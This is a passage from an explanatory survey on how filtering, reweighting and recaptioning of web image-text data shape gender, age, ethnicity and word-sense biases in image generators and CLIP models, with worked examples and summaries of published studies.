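$$I(x_i, c) = g_c^{\top} H^{-1} g_i$$

Here *g_i* describes how training picture *x_i* would change the model's parameters, and *g_c* describes the change that would strengthen concept *c*. *H* adjusts for how sensitive the training error is to each parameter. A high score means the training picture pushes the model towards the concept. To separate a character from a drawing style, the method compares the model's noise predictions for "pencil drawing of Pikachu" and "pencil drawing".

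Park and colleagues first tested this on a case where they knew the answer. They trained a small model on red circles, blue circles and blue triangles, but no red triangles. Then they had it draw red triangles, and traced the shape and the colour separately to the training pictures. On average, 80% of the ten highest-scoring pictures had the right shape and 90% had the right colour. Two earlier methods, which trace a picture as a whole, always found the right shape but never the right colour.

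In a harder test, Stable Diffusion 1.4 learned a new concept from a few example pictures, and the method had to find those examples among 100,000 pictures from LAION. Across 48 cases, the method recovered about 96% of the examples in its top ten results, compared with 4% for the method it builds on.

Nobody knows which pictures taught Stable Diffusion the concepts it learned in its original training. When the researchers traced a picture of a cat in graffiti style, the method returned pictures of cats for one concept and graffiti for the other. These results are plausible, but an ordinary image search could produce the same ones. The method also searched only 100,000 pictures, a tiny part of the training data, so it may have missed the most influential ones. To prove that the highest-scoring pictures taught the model a concept, researchers would have to retrain it without them and check whether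 the concept became weaker.

Tracing could still connect a model's behaviour to particular labelling conventions. An auditor could trace the costume in a generated picture of a nurse, group the highest-scoring training pictures by the kind of website they came from, and compare the result with a random sample of training pictures captioned "nurse". If costume shops supplied 20% of the random sample and 80% of the highest-scoring pictures, the auditor would have good reason to test the effect of removing or recaptioning the shops' pictures.

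## Filtering and rebalancing the data

If an auditor finds that an image generator draws nurses in costumes because of image-text pairs from costume shops, the simplest fix is to remove those pairs from the training data. A less drastic fix is to keep them but change how often they are used in training. Neither method rewrites the captions, so both take little enough compute to use on billions of pairs, but both also have effects the developer didn't intend.

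### How a filter shrinks a group

As an invented example, suppose a dataset has 100,000 captions about people, of which 1,000 contain "Desi". Sexual pictures accompany 30% of the "Desi" captions and 5% of the others, and the developer removes all of these image-caption pairs.

| Captions | Original data | Sexual pairs | Left after dropping them | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With "Desi" | 1,000 | 300 | 700 | 950 |
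| Others | 99,000 | 4,950 | 94,050 | 94,050 |
| Share with "Desi" | 1.00% | 5.7% | 0.74% | 1.00% |

The sexual pictures are gone, but so is about a quarter of the group's share of the data. The same arithmetic made mothers look older when Creţu and colleagues removed pictures of children. To restore the share, the developer gives each remaining "Desi" pair a weight equal to the ratio of the two survival rates:

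$$\text{weight} = \frac{0.95}{0.70} = 1.36$$

Training then draws these pairs 1.36 times as often as the others, or multiplies their training error by 1.36, which has the same effect on average. Díaz and colleagues warned that removing sexual content could delete nearly half of the captions with certain queer identity terms, which would require a weight of about 1.9. Weighting restores a group's share of the data but adds no new examples, so the model still has only 700 different "Desi" pairs to learn from.

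Real filters also miss some pictures. If this one missed 10% of the sexual pairs, 30 would remain among 730 "Desi" captions and 495 among 94,545 others. The sexual share of "Desi" captions would fall from 30% to 4.1%, a large improvement for an image generator. But the lift between "Desi" and sexual pictures would rise from 5.7 to 7.5, because "Desi" captions would still make up 5.7% of the sexual pairs but a smaller share of all pairs. An ideal CLIP scores pairs by lift, so a search engine built on it might rank sexual pictures as highly for "Desi" as before. Giving every "Desi" pair a higher weight wouldn't help, because the 30 missed pairs would get it too.

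### How OpenAI corrected its filter for DALL-E 2

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how, in 2022, the company used classifiers to remove violent and sexual pictures from the hundreds of millions of captioned images it was preparing to train DALL-E 2. It set the classifiers to miss as few of these pictures as possible, reasoning that it's easier to teach a model more later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed pictures didn't break OpenAI's content policy.

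OpenAI tested the effect of filtering by training one copy of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, on the full data and another on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the first copy generated more images of men than women, and the second generated almost only men. Filtering also made "woman" 14% less frequent in the captions, but "man" only 6% less frequent. OpenAI suspected that the dataset showed women in sexualised settings more often than men, and that its filtering classifiers might also be biased.

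The average losses are too small to explain the CEO pictures. If women made up 20% of the CEOs in the training pictures and the filter removed women and men at those rates, the share of women would hardly change:

$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.86}{0.20 \times 0.86 + 0.80 \times 0.94} = 18.6\%$$

The filter may have removed a far larger share of the women captioned as CEOs than of women in general, or the model may have amplified a small change. OpenAI published no counts for that prompt, so the difference could also come from a small number of pictures.

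OpenAI didn't choose the groups to correct by hand. It trained another classifier to guess whether a picture *x* came from the full dataset or the filtered one, and turned the guess into a weight:

$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{full} \mid x)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid x)}$$

If the classifier gives a picture an 80% probability of coming from the full dataset, the picture gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. OpenAI deliberately kept the classifier crude, because a precise one might learn the filter's exact rule instead of the broad kinds of picture that the filter had thinned out. The weights brought the frequencies of "woman" and "man" within about 1% of their original values. After further training with the weights, a GLIDE model trained on the filtered data also behaved much more like the unfiltered one.

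The weights are designed to reproduce the original data, including its surplus of male CEOs. They are also highest for pictures that resemble the removed ones, so they may increase the share of revealing pictures of women that only just passed the filter, which counting the word "woman" wouldn't detect.

For DALL-E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* attributes a larger training dataset and less bias against generating women to the looser filters. More precise filters leave less imbalance to correct by reweighting the training examples.

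OpenAI also removed near-duplicate pictures to stop DALL-E 2 from copying its training data. This cut the dataset by almost a quarter, and human raters slightly preferred the model trained on the rest. Removing duplicates should also reduce the influence of shops with repetitive listings, although OpenAI didn't test this.

### What a CLIP filter keeps

Developers also filter for quality, which can unintentionally change who appears in the data. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Agnew and colleagues (2024) audited the kind of CLIP filter that LAION used. They applied it to 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool, kept the highest-scoring 30%, and compared pass rates, the share of each group's pairs that the filter kept.

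Pass rates for captions with identity words ranged from about 30% to about 70%. "Gay", "lesbian", "transgender" and "homosexual" had among the lowest rates, as did "Christian" and Latinx terms. Captions with "woman" or "women" passed 61% of the time. English captions overall passed 48% of the time, so a word whose captions pass 30% of the time loses more than a third of its share of English captions. Giving the captions that pass a weight of 48 / 30 = 1.6 would restore that share.

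The filter may be responding to sexually explicit content rather than to the identity words themselves. The same audit found 211 sexually explicit captions on websites classed as unsafe for work, and only 11 passed the filter. If queer identity words often occur in explicit captions, as they do in LAION-400M, their pass rates would be low even if the filter treated a gay couple's wedding photographs like any other couple's. Comparing pass rates within one kind of website would help separate these explanations.

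For the pictures, Hong and colleagues used Amazon's face-analysis software on about 11,000 images that each contained one face. The female share fell from 41.3% before filtering to 37.9% afterwards, and the gap between male and female faces depended on age.

| Estimated age | Female faces | Passed | Male faces | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 203 | 28% | 105 | 23% |
| 10–19 | 624 | 24% | 379 | 23% |
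| 40–49 | 348 | 20% | 799 | 28% |
| 50–59 | 243 | 24% | 737 | 28% |
| 60–69 | 54 | 22% | 290 | 28% |

The evidence that the filter excludes older women more often is fairly solid. Over the three older groups combined, 22% of female faces passed and 28% of male faces did, a gap of six percentage points with a margin of error of about four. The paper also lists younger men among the groups excluded more often, but the evidence for this comes from boys and teenagers, for whom the gap is only two points with a margin of error of about five, so it could easily be due to chance.

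Hong and colleagues report that groups that are already scarce generally lose the most in filtering. Their results for race don't fit this pattern. When they grouped faces by their CLIP representations, two thirds fell into the White group, which passed the filter less often than the Black and Latino groups. The results for language fit better, since English captions made up 35.5% of the data before filtering and, based on the pass rates, about 57% afterwards.

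The filter also changes the balance between labelling conventions. About 65% of pairs from stock-photo sites passed, compared with about 15% from social networks. If both kinds of site supplied the same number of captions with a given word before filtering, the stock sites would supply more than four times as many afterwards. This may help a model learn words for age and ethnicity, which stock agencies ask contributors to state, but it also ties those words to posed photographs.

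Using a neural network to select image-text pairs may also strengthen associations. Among the CLIP models that Ghate and colleagues compared, those trained on pairs selected this way showed the strongest effects, though their datasets also differed in other ways.

### What the aesthetics predictor favours

Many image generators learn from data that has also been filtered for attractiveness. LAION's aesthetics predictor scores each picture from its CLIP vector, and a common cut-off is 6.5 out of 10. Only about one in 1,900 pictures in LAION-Aesthetics scores that high, so small differences in average score can greatly change who remains in the data.

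In their 2026 audit, Taylor and colleagues calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between identity terms in captions and a predictor score of at least 6.5. Captions that mention women appeared among the high-scoring pictures more often than expected by chance, while captions that mention men or LGBTQ+ people appeared less often. The predictor also favoured pictures whose captions mention Hindus, Buddhists or Christians over those whose captions mention Jews or Muslims.

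Since the predictor uses only the picture, its scores must depend on something in the pictures that people caption with the word "Muslim", not on the word itself. Its scores for two art collections suggest what that might be. Among paintings from the online encyclopedia WikiArt, 11.7% of cityscapes and 4.9% of portraits scored at least 6.5, but none of 4,968 abstract paintings did. Of 249,351 pictures from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, only 177 reached that cut-off. Sixty of those were Japanese woodblock prints, and none were among the 13,054 pictures from the Islamic art department.

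The predictor's training data may explain some of these patterns. About 60% of the pictures came from an English-language photography contest site, and most of the rest were AI-generated pictures rated by enthusiasts. If captions with "woman" often accompany polished portraits and captions with "Muslim" often accompany news photographs, a predictor that scores contest-style photographs higher could produce the caption results without responding directly to gender or religion, though filtering would still remove the same people's pictures from the data. An auditor could test this explanation by comparing only portraits from the same kind of website.

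LAION-Aesthetics applies an aesthetics filter to pairs that have already passed LAION's CLIP filter, so the pass rates multiply. A group that passes each filter at 80% of the average rate ends up with 64% of its original share. The filters can also have opposite effects, since the CLIP filter kept fewer female faces and the aesthetics predictor favours captions that mention women. Counting each group after every step shows which filter caused a change.

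### Balancing the data for CLIP

Weights can also aim at a distribution that the original data never had. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, tested this with a method called Multi-Modal Moment Matching, or M4. It corrects two things at once: how often each group appears, and how often each group appears with a given occupation. Let *s* be 1 if a pair shows a woman and 0 otherwise, *y* be 1 if it shows a nurse, and π be the target share of women. M4 looks for weights *q* such that, averaged over the dataset,

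$$\mathbb{E}[q\,(s-\pi)] \approx 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}[q\,(s-\pi)\,y] \approx 0$$

The first condition sets the overall share of women to π, and the second sets the share of women among nurses to π. The developer keeps each pair with a probability equal to its weight, which lies between 0 and 1. An invented dataset of 1,000 people, with a target of 50%, shows how much data this can remove.

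| | Women before | Men before | Women kept | Men kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 80 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Everyone else | 420 | 480 | 420 | 420 |

Before balancing, 16% of the women and 4% of the men are nurses, and afterwards 4.5% of each group are. The dataset shrinks by only 12%, but the number of nurses falls by 60%, because dropping pairs can't add male nurses and so evens out the rates mostly by removing female ones.

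Alabdulmohsin and colleagues labelled gender and occupation separately for the picture, using a classifier, and for the caption, using word searches. M4 then removed the correlation between gender and occupation across every combination of these labels, such as gender in the picture and occupation in the caption. This matters for labelling conventions because a caption can add an association that the picture doesn't have. The researchers kept about 90% of their data, the most that still met the conditions, and trained more than 150 models, most on a billion image-text pairs each from the web.

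Balancing the data reduced both kinds of bias, but one changed faster than the other. When a picture gave no evidence of gender, the model's preference for "man" or "woman" depended mostly on the most recent training data, even if that was only the final 10% of training. A developer could therefore correct this preference in an existing model with little additional training on balanced data. The links between gender and occupations changed gradually with the amount of balanced training, so the researchers recommend using balanced data from the start. The models still distinguished men from women about as well as before, so the reduction in bias did not come from losing the concept of gender.

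The researchers also tried to remove correlations between gender and 42 everyday objects, such as briefcases and computers. They reasoned that a model might still link pilots with men because cockpits look like machines, and machines appear with men elsewhere in the data. The extra conditions reduced the general preference for one gender but worsened the occupation results, probably because the weights couldn't meet so many conditions at once.

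Balancing the data made models slightly better at classifying objects, but its main drawback was that they became worse at matching pictures with captions. The likely reason is that M4 had removed many pictures of people. People rarely appear in the object tests, but about 40% of the captions in COCO, one of the matching tests, mention them. Removing pictures of people at random had the same effect, which supports this explanation.

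In another experiment, the researchers used SigLIP, a newer relative of CLIP, and first discarded pairs whose picture and caption matched poorly. They tested which of two pictures, one of a man and one of a woman, the model selected for a given occupation. The table shows the difference between how often it selected the man and how often it selected the woman, for the occupation where that difference was largest.

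| Test pictures | Without balancing | With balancing |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| MIAP (everyday scenes) | 28.4 | 20.5 |

On FairFace, the model chose one gender about 65% of the time, down from about 69%, so most of the bias remained. This run included the 42 objects, and leaving them out might have reduced the occupation bias further. Balancing no longer made search worse, as the model placed a correct COCO caption among its top five results 87.1% of the time with balancing and 86.0% without it.

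The experiment changed the model, the filtering and the amount of training together, so it doesn't show which of them removed the drop in performance. If the quality filter did, it may also have excluded some data in its own way, since it scores how well text and picture match, as the CLIP filter does. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing alone isn't enough. They tested it only for gender and only on models that match pictures with text, so the results may not carry over to image generators.

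### Words that keep both senses

Weights work best when two concepts are distinct but appear together too often. In the earlier invented dataset, 1,500 of the 20,000 "wheelchair" captions also contain "hospital". Keeping only 93 of those 1,500 would lower hospital's share of the wheelchair captions to its base rate of 0.5%, while losing only 7% of the wheelchair captions. This misses hospital scenes whose captions don't contain the word, but most of the remaining pairs show wheelchairs elsewhere.

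A word with two senses is harder to fix this way, because filters and weights act on whole image-caption pairs. They can make one sense rarer, but they can't give it a different name. In the invented "nurse" example, costume shops supplied a fifth of the captions, and 20.6% of the pictures showed a costume. Lowering that to 5% would mean dropping about 87% of the shops' pairs, and the remaining costumes would still share a label with the hospital nurses.

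Hong and colleagues planned to compare pass rates for "white" and "black" as words for people in their audit, but gave up because most captions containing those words described clothes. A developer who raised the weight of every "black" caption to include more Black people would mainly increase the weight of images of black shoes and dresses.

Reweighting the data also can't show which of two women in a stock photograph the keyword "Asian" describes. A developer could drop every image-text pair in which "girl" refers to an adult, but a person or model would first have to look at each picture to decide whether it does. The developer could then change "girl" to "woman" and keep the picture instead of dropping it.

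## Rewriting the captions

To recaption a dataset, a developer has a captioning model write a new description of every image, then trains on those descriptions instead of the alt text or alongside it. The captioning model's habits become the labelling convention, so a word's meaning depends more on how that one model uses it and less on its average use across thousands of websites.

### From alt text to new caption

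The developer first chooses a captioning model, and cost limits the choice. *GPIC* (2026), an open collection of 100 million images, used Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, a small open model that offered the best balance of quality and speed. Writing the captions, most of them short or medium in length, took about 1,500 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). Aubin and colleagues captioned a similar number of images with four models, three of which write long descriptions. That took roughly 138,000 GPU-hours, or 79% of the computing used to build their dataset, though some of the captioning ran on slower chips.

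The captioning model's instructions set the length of each caption, what it should name, and how to handle anything unclear in the picture. Describing people needs the most thought, but developers don't always include a rule for it. The captioning prompt for *Lens* (2026), an image generator, has instructions to include colours, postures, printed text and the names of celebrities, but no rule about age, gender or ethnicity. When captions mention these therefore depends on the captioning model, as it once depended on web authors.

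Suppose a costume shop's alt text reads "Naughty Nurse Girls Fancy Dress White M". The photograph shows a woman of about thirty in a short white dress, with a toy stethoscope. Three invented captions show different ways to rewrite the alt text.

| New caption | What it keeps | What it loses or adds |
|---|---|---|
| "A nurse in a white dress" | The word "nurse", in the style of a short prompt | Loses the fact that this is a costume, so "nurse" stays tied to costumes |
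| "A young blond woman in a short white dress with a stethoscope, against a plain background" | What the picture shows | Loses both "nurse" and "costume"; "young" is a guess |
| "An adult woman models a nurse costume, a short white dress with a toy stethoscope" | The kind of product, taken from the alt text | Loses the size; would be wrong if the alt text were wrong |

Only the caption with "nurse costume" separates the two senses of "nurse", and a model trained on it can still draw the costume on request.

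Next, the developer decides how much of the old text to keep. Alt text contains names and short phrases like those people type, so many developers mix the two. *On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) describes a model that received an old or a new caption with equal probability each time it saw a picture. In the earlier "nurse" example, costumes made up 20.6% of the pictures captioned "nurse". If the new captions call every costume a "nurse costume" and every other picture "nurse", and half the captions are still old ones, the share of costumes beside "nurse" alone is

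$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.206}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.794} = 11.5\%$$

With 5% old captions, it is 1.3%. To use more of the old text without the old association, a developer can keep alt text from the stock agencies and drop alt text from the costume shops.

Training then proceeds as before, and the developer checks whether the association has weakened.

### RECAP, DALL-E 3 and a billion new captions

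In *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words*, Segalis, Valevski and colleagues (2023) introduced RECAP, a method for training image generators on rewritten captions. They fine-tuned a Google captioning model on 100 pictures with short and detailed captions written by people, then used it to recaption 10 million LAION photographs. They continued training Stable Diffusion 1.4 on these photographs, with equal shares of short and long captions. Raters judged that 48.1% of the retrained model's pictures followed the prompt, compared with 29.3% before. A control model trained on the same photographs with their original alt text reached 33.4%, so most of the gain came from the new captions.

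One of the researchers' examples resembles an entanglement. Given the prompt "A pizza near a pineapple", the original model put the pineapple on the pizza, while the retrained model put it beside the pizza. The researchers chose this example themselves and didn't measure how often such associations weakened.

OpenAI used the same idea for DALL-E 3, also in 2023. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, Betker, Goh and colleagues tested mixtures with 65%, 80%, 90% and 95% new captions. The 65% model did much worse than the others, and DALL-E 3 used 95%. They kept some human text because an image model can pick up a captioner's smallest habits, such as starting every caption with "a". They concluded from their tests that new captions had no downside, but the tests measured how well pictures matched captions, which is weak evidence about the pictures' variety or who appears in them.

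Li, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?*, recaptioned about 1.3 billion pictures. They asked the captioning model only for a detailed caption, as descriptive as possible, and the average length rose from about 10 to 49 words or word pieces. They then trained both CLIP models and image generators on different mixtures of the original and new captions. For the generators, the table gives FID, which measures how much a set of generated pictures differs from real photographs, so lower is better.

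| Original captions in the mix | CLIP, correct object class | CLIP, right picture found for a caption | Generator FID, short prompts | Generator FID, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.7% | 37.7% | 32.5 | 36.2 |
| 50% | 67.2% | 42.7% | 35.3 | 30.2 |
| 10% | 58.4% | 40.5% | 36.0 | 27.2 |
| None | 36.0% | 34.1% | 37.6 | 27.8 |

When trained without any original captions, CLIP lost almost half its accuracy at naming objects. The image generators improved with long prompts but got worse with short ones, for which FID rose by five points. Li and colleagues describe this rise as no significant improvement. The best mixture of original and rewritten captions therefore depends on whether the model has to name objects or generate images, and on how long its users' prompts are.

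### Captioning in 2025 and 2026

Developers now routinely rewrite captions, according to the survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026). Their methods differ mainly in how many kinds of caption they write and how they use the original text.

The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes four kinds of caption. General captions describe the scene at varying lengths and in several languages. Text captions transcribe slides, posters and comics. Knowledge captions add background information the picture doesn't show, and structured captions list the parts of a diagram and how they relate. Its account of these captions doesn't cover how to describe people.

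*Nucleus-Image* (2026) describes a generator whose developers sort alt text by a CLIP-based matching score. They keep text that matches its picture well, replace text that matches poorly, and for scores from 0.30 to 0.65 have a model write a better caption from both the picture and the old text. They also record where each caption came from, which would help an auditor. But sorting by this score doesn't filter out unwanted labelling conventions. CLIP may give "nurse" a high score for a picture of a costume, in which case the alt text would stay.

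The captioning prompt for *SeFi-Image* (2026) supplies tags and recognised text as context but instructs the model to follow the image when they conflict with it. It also requires the answer in JSON, a format with named fields. The survey reports that the earlier Qwen-Image used such fields to separate the description from the image's style, watermark and printed text. Fields could also separate the descriptions of different people. In a stock photograph of two women, a keyword list can't show which of them "Asian" describes, but a separate entry for each woman would.

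*i1* (2026), an open recipe for image generators, found that results improved when each picture had several captions and was cropped before being captioned. A caption of the full picture may mention things the crop removes. If the crop cuts out a hospital bed, for example, a caption written before cropping could still associate the wheelchair left in the picture with a hospital.

Several of these projects depend on the Qwen3-VL family of models. GPIC, i1 and JoyAI-Image (a generator covered in the survey) used versions of it to write captions, and Qwen-Image-2.0 uses it to process prompts. If these models tend to describe women in their twenties as "girls", the pattern could spread to generators whose developers never shared any data. Aubin and colleagues used four captioning models because a single one can bias the text, but this reduces the risk only where the four models have different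 biases.

### The same pictures with different captions

In *How to Train your Text-to-Image Model*, Brack, Katakol and colleagues (2025) used a million LAION pictures to isolate the effect of captions. They started every model from Stable Diffusion 1.1 and trained it on the same pictures in the same order, with four passes through the set, varying only the captions. They trained one model on the original alt text and the others on captions from a smaller LLaVA-Next, a larger LLaVA-Next, or the still larger InternVL2.

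The instruction was to describe the objects and scene within a set number of words, so that someone could use the text as a prompt. The researchers tested each model on more than a thousand subjects, using four prompts per subject (minimal, short, medium and long) and generating ten pictures per prompt.

Extra training on dense InternVL2 captions, limited to 60 words, improved prompt-following at every prompt length. Captions from weaker captioners helped less, and the models trained on LLaVA captions followed minimal prompts worse than they had before the extra training. The model trained on alt text produced the images that scored highest on LAION's aesthetics predictor.

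Dense captions also reduced variety. For "fog rolling into New York City", the model trained on them produced very similar pictures, and minimal prompts often produced plain grey backgrounds. Dense captions describe the background, so a prompt that doesn't mention one is unlike anything in the training data, and the model seems to produce the most generic one. Training on captions of random length recovered much of the variety and attractiveness while keeping the gain in prompt-following, and Brack and colleagues recommend it.

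Another experiment in *How to Train your Text-to-Image Model* comes close to pooling labelling conventions on purpose. InternVL2 wrote captions as 20 different characters, including a photographer who noticed lighting and a biologist who noticed species. The paper's supplement reports a model's ratings of how well pictures matched their prompts after training on each kind of text. The score was 0.650 for ordinary captions of random length, 0.631 for the characters' captions, and 0.602 for alt text. Mixing styles of description thus made prompts less effective, even though the same model wrote both sets of captions.

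### What the experiment shows about bias

To examine gender, Brack and colleagues generated 100 pictures for each of 150 occupations. Men made up 68% of the people in the training pictures for these occupations.

| Training captions | Men in the captions | Men in the generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None (before the extra training) | – | 52% |
| Original alt text | 41% | 62% |
| Dense captions | 68% | 70% |
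| Captions of random length | 67% | 70% |

The captions must have caused the eight-point gap between 62% and 70%, unless chance differences in training did. Sampling error is only about one point with 15,000 pictures per model, but the comparison seems to use only one training run for each set of captions.

The training pictures appear to matter more than the captions. Alt text mentioned men less often than women, yet the share of men in the output of the model trained on it rose from 52% to 62%, towards the 68% in the training pictures. The conclusion in the supplement is similar, with the caveat that the training pictures don't closely predict the results either. For "psychologist", men made up less than 30% of the people in both the training pictures and the captions, but about 80% of those in the generated pictures. Brack and colleagues suspect this is because the dataset has too few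 psychologists.

The result for alt text is also awkward for the idea that unequal marking makes models favour men. If the 41% covers only captions that state a gender, those captions name women's gender about three times as often as men's. Suppose they do so for 60% of women and 20% of men. Pictures without a stated gender would then be

$$\frac{0.68 \times 0.80}{0.68 \times 0.80 + 0.32 \times 0.40} = 81\%$$

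male, and a model trained on them should draw more than 68% men when the prompt doesn't mention gender. This one drew fewer. It may simply have learned less about occupations from noisy captions and stayed closer to its starting point of 52%. Longer training, or training from scratch, would help settle this.

Accurate captions therefore brought the model's results closer to its training pictures, which showed mostly men, but didn't make them more balanced. The experiment didn't test words with two senses, such as "nurse", which can mean a person or a costume. New captions should help more with these words. Other researchers could test this using the more than 39 million captions that Brack and colleagues have published for the same million pictures.

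### Biases the captioner brings

Captioning models learned from web data and from people's descriptions, and they also have their own tendencies. *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning* (2023) warned that generated captions inherit the biases of the model that writes them. *From Descriptive Richness to Bias* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2024) measured this for COCO photographs by comparing the human captions with three kinds of enriched caption. ShareGPT4V captions come from GPT-4 with vision. FuseCap and CapsFusion captions come from ChatGPT, which combined the human caption with the output of other vision models.

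The main measure, LIC, is how much better software can guess a person's gender from generated captions than from human-written ones when the gendered words are hidden.

| Captions | Average length, in tokens | Wrong gender | LIC | Mention an object not in the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 11.3 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| CapsFusion | 16.9 | 1.4% | 1.2 | 3.5% |
| FuseCap | 39.8 | 3.2% | 14.3 | 9.2% |
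| ShareGPT4V | 166.1 | 2.5% | 17.4 | 20.7% |

Hirota and colleagues conclude that more descriptive captions are more biased. The wrong genders and invented objects are errors, but LIC is harder to interpret because a longer caption gives the software more clues about gender, and some of them are accurate. If more women than men in the photographs carry handbags, an accurate caption that mentions the handbag raises the score. Part of the increase may come from an association that was already in the photographs and that the longer captions now include.

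The researchers also trained captioning models on each set and reported that the models usually made the problems worse. This happened with human captions as well as rich ones. Gender errors rose from 0% to 3.1% after training on the human captions, a larger increase than the rise from 2.5% to 3.4% after training on ShareGPT4V's.

CapsFusion did best of the three, which seems to support giving the captioner the original text, at least when that text is a careful human description, as it was there. A shop's product title would help the captioner less and give it more text to copy.

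Generated descriptions can also link gender with crime. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* found crime-related words nearly three times as often in model-written descriptions of men as in those of women. Some of this difference may come from what the pictures show rather than from bias in the captioner, and Girrbach and colleagues say the two causes are hard to separate. Testing the captioner on pairs of pictures that differ only in the person's apparent gender might help.

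### Deciding what to say about people

A captioning model can guess someone's age, gender or ethnicity, or leave it out, and both choices have drawbacks. If new captions never mention ethnicity, "Desi" is no longer associated with pornography, but users also can't prompt for a Desi wedding and expect to get one. A generator can still favor certain ages when captions leave age out. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, software estimated an average age of 26.5 for the people that Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image generated from neutral prompts.

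A fixed vocabulary for age prevents the worst confusion. The instructions could allow only "baby", "child", "teenager", "adult", "older adult" and "unknown", with an age range for each. The captioner would then never call a grown woman a "girl", even if the alt text does. It should apply these words to everyone whose age is clear, because mentioning age only for older people would reintroduce unequal marking.

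A captioner that chooses from a fixed list of age labels will still sometimes call a young-looking adult a teenager. "Unknown" is a useful option because a missing detail probably does less harm than a wrong one. Cheng, Patel and Yang found in *Precision or Recall?* that the accuracy of captions mattered more than their completeness for how well pictures matched prompts. No age label should decide whether a sexual picture stays in the dataset, since a captioner can't verify that anyone is an adult.

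Ethnicity is harder because a captioner can infer it only from appearance. A stock agency's text may be based on a model release signed by the person pictured, which would make it better evidence than the picture. The developer could allow the captioner to repeat an ethnic term from such a source but not to add its own.

### Names, slang and local knowledge

Li and colleagues replaced the alt text "Western Kingbird" with a caption describing a small grey and yellow bird on a branch, and "Moyie BC railway" with one describing a yellow train beside water. Both descriptions are accurate, but a model can't learn from them what a western kingbird looks like or where Moyie is. This probably contributes to CLIP's loss of accuracy on a test of naming objects, since many of the test's classes are breeds and species. Part of the loss may also occur because the test's labels are much shorter than the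 captions.

A captioner asked to supply names can give false ones. Betker and colleagues found that their captioner often invented a genus and species for botanical drawings, even when the correct name was printed in the picture. DALL-E 3 then had trouble drawing particular species. The Lens prompt includes an instruction to name well-known landmarks and dishes, which a captioner may recognise, but this won't help with less familiar subjects, such as a village festival.

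Slang and dialect are likely to become rarer for the same reason. A captioner that always writes "eggplant" removes "brinjal" from the training text, although "brinjal" caused no confusion. Replacing "whip" with "car" where it means a car is more of a tradeoff, because it ends the confusion between the word's two meanings but also removes the only examples from which a model could learn the slang.

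Developers can tell the captioning model what they already know about a picture. *Pristine Models* (2026) gave Google's Gemini each picture with its known class label and required it to use the label to name the main subject. Web pictures lack such labels, so developers have to use the alt text instead. The risk is that the model may describe the text rather than the picture. *Institutional Books* (2026) gave its captioner illustrations together with text from the same page, and when an illustration was unclear, the model sometimes summarised the page, despite instructions meant to prevent this.

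A captioner that copies words from the alt text would bring back the old labelling convention. For example, if it receives "Naughty Nurse Girls Fancy Dress", it may write "girls". The instructions should let it copy names of people, places, species and products, but require it to choose age words from the fixed list. For dialect words, the developer can keep the original and add the standard word, as in "brinjal (eggplant)".

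### Short prompts and old text encoders

Rewriting the training captions doesn't change how people write prompts. A prompt such as "bass" is still ambiguous, and text that short is rare in training when all the captions are long. Training on captions of random length helps the model handle short prompts, but it doesn't resolve the ambiguity.

Betker and colleagues had GPT-4 expand short prompts into detailed ones. This helped DALL-E 3 draw complicated scenes, but a language model can add assumptions about people that weren't in the prompt. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) tested eight image generators on 1,024 prompts about occupations. The four that used a large language model to process prompts followed them better than the other four but showed stronger imbalances in gender, age, ethnicity and appearance.

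These generators also differ in their training data, so the comparison can't isolate the language model's effect. A better test removed the hidden instructions for how the language model should interpret a prompt, and the encoded prompts for occupations then had weaker associations with gender. The same study had the language model write new instructions for each prompt, warning against stereotypes but preserving anything the user had specified. This reduced the imbalances, while Qwen-Image's score on a standard test of prompt-following fell only slightly, from 0.877 to 0.874.

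Old associations can also survive in the text encoder, which developers often freeze, or leave unchanged, while training the rest of the generator. If CLIP's text encoder learned from web captions to associate "nurse" partly with a costume, its vector for the word still contains that association after the images are recaptioned. The rest of the network can learn to ignore the association, but only to the extent that training on the new captions favors doing so.

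Segalis and colleagues measured what freezing costs. They used software to check whether pictures contained the object in the prompt.

| Parts trained on the new captions | Requested object present |
|---|---|
| None | 80.8% |
| Text encoder only | 82.0% |
| Image network only, with the encoder frozen | 84.0% |
| Both | 86.2% |

Training with a frozen encoder therefore still produced about 60% of the gain. The test covered everyday objects, so it doesn't show whether an unwanted association would weaken as much. If one persists, the developer can also train the encoder and include examples of the word senses it should keep, a precaution from *DialectGen*.

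### Checks before and after

Before paying for millions of captions, a developer can run the captioning model on a few thousand pictures from each kind of website. With human labels for the same pictures, the developer can compare how often the old and new captions mention gender and age and how often each age word is correct, and count how many correct names from the alt text the new captions keep. The developer should also repeat the count of sexual words beside terms such as "Desi", using the same search patterns.

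*BioPro* (2025) offers a check for guessed gender. COCO has 3,410 photographs in which the person's gender is unclear, for example because the person faces away. Let *BRₙ* be the share of captions for these pictures that contain gender words, and *BRₑ* the share for pictures where gender is clear. The combined error is

$$\text{CBR} = \sqrt{BR_n^2 + (BR_e - BR_e^{\text{base}})^2}$$

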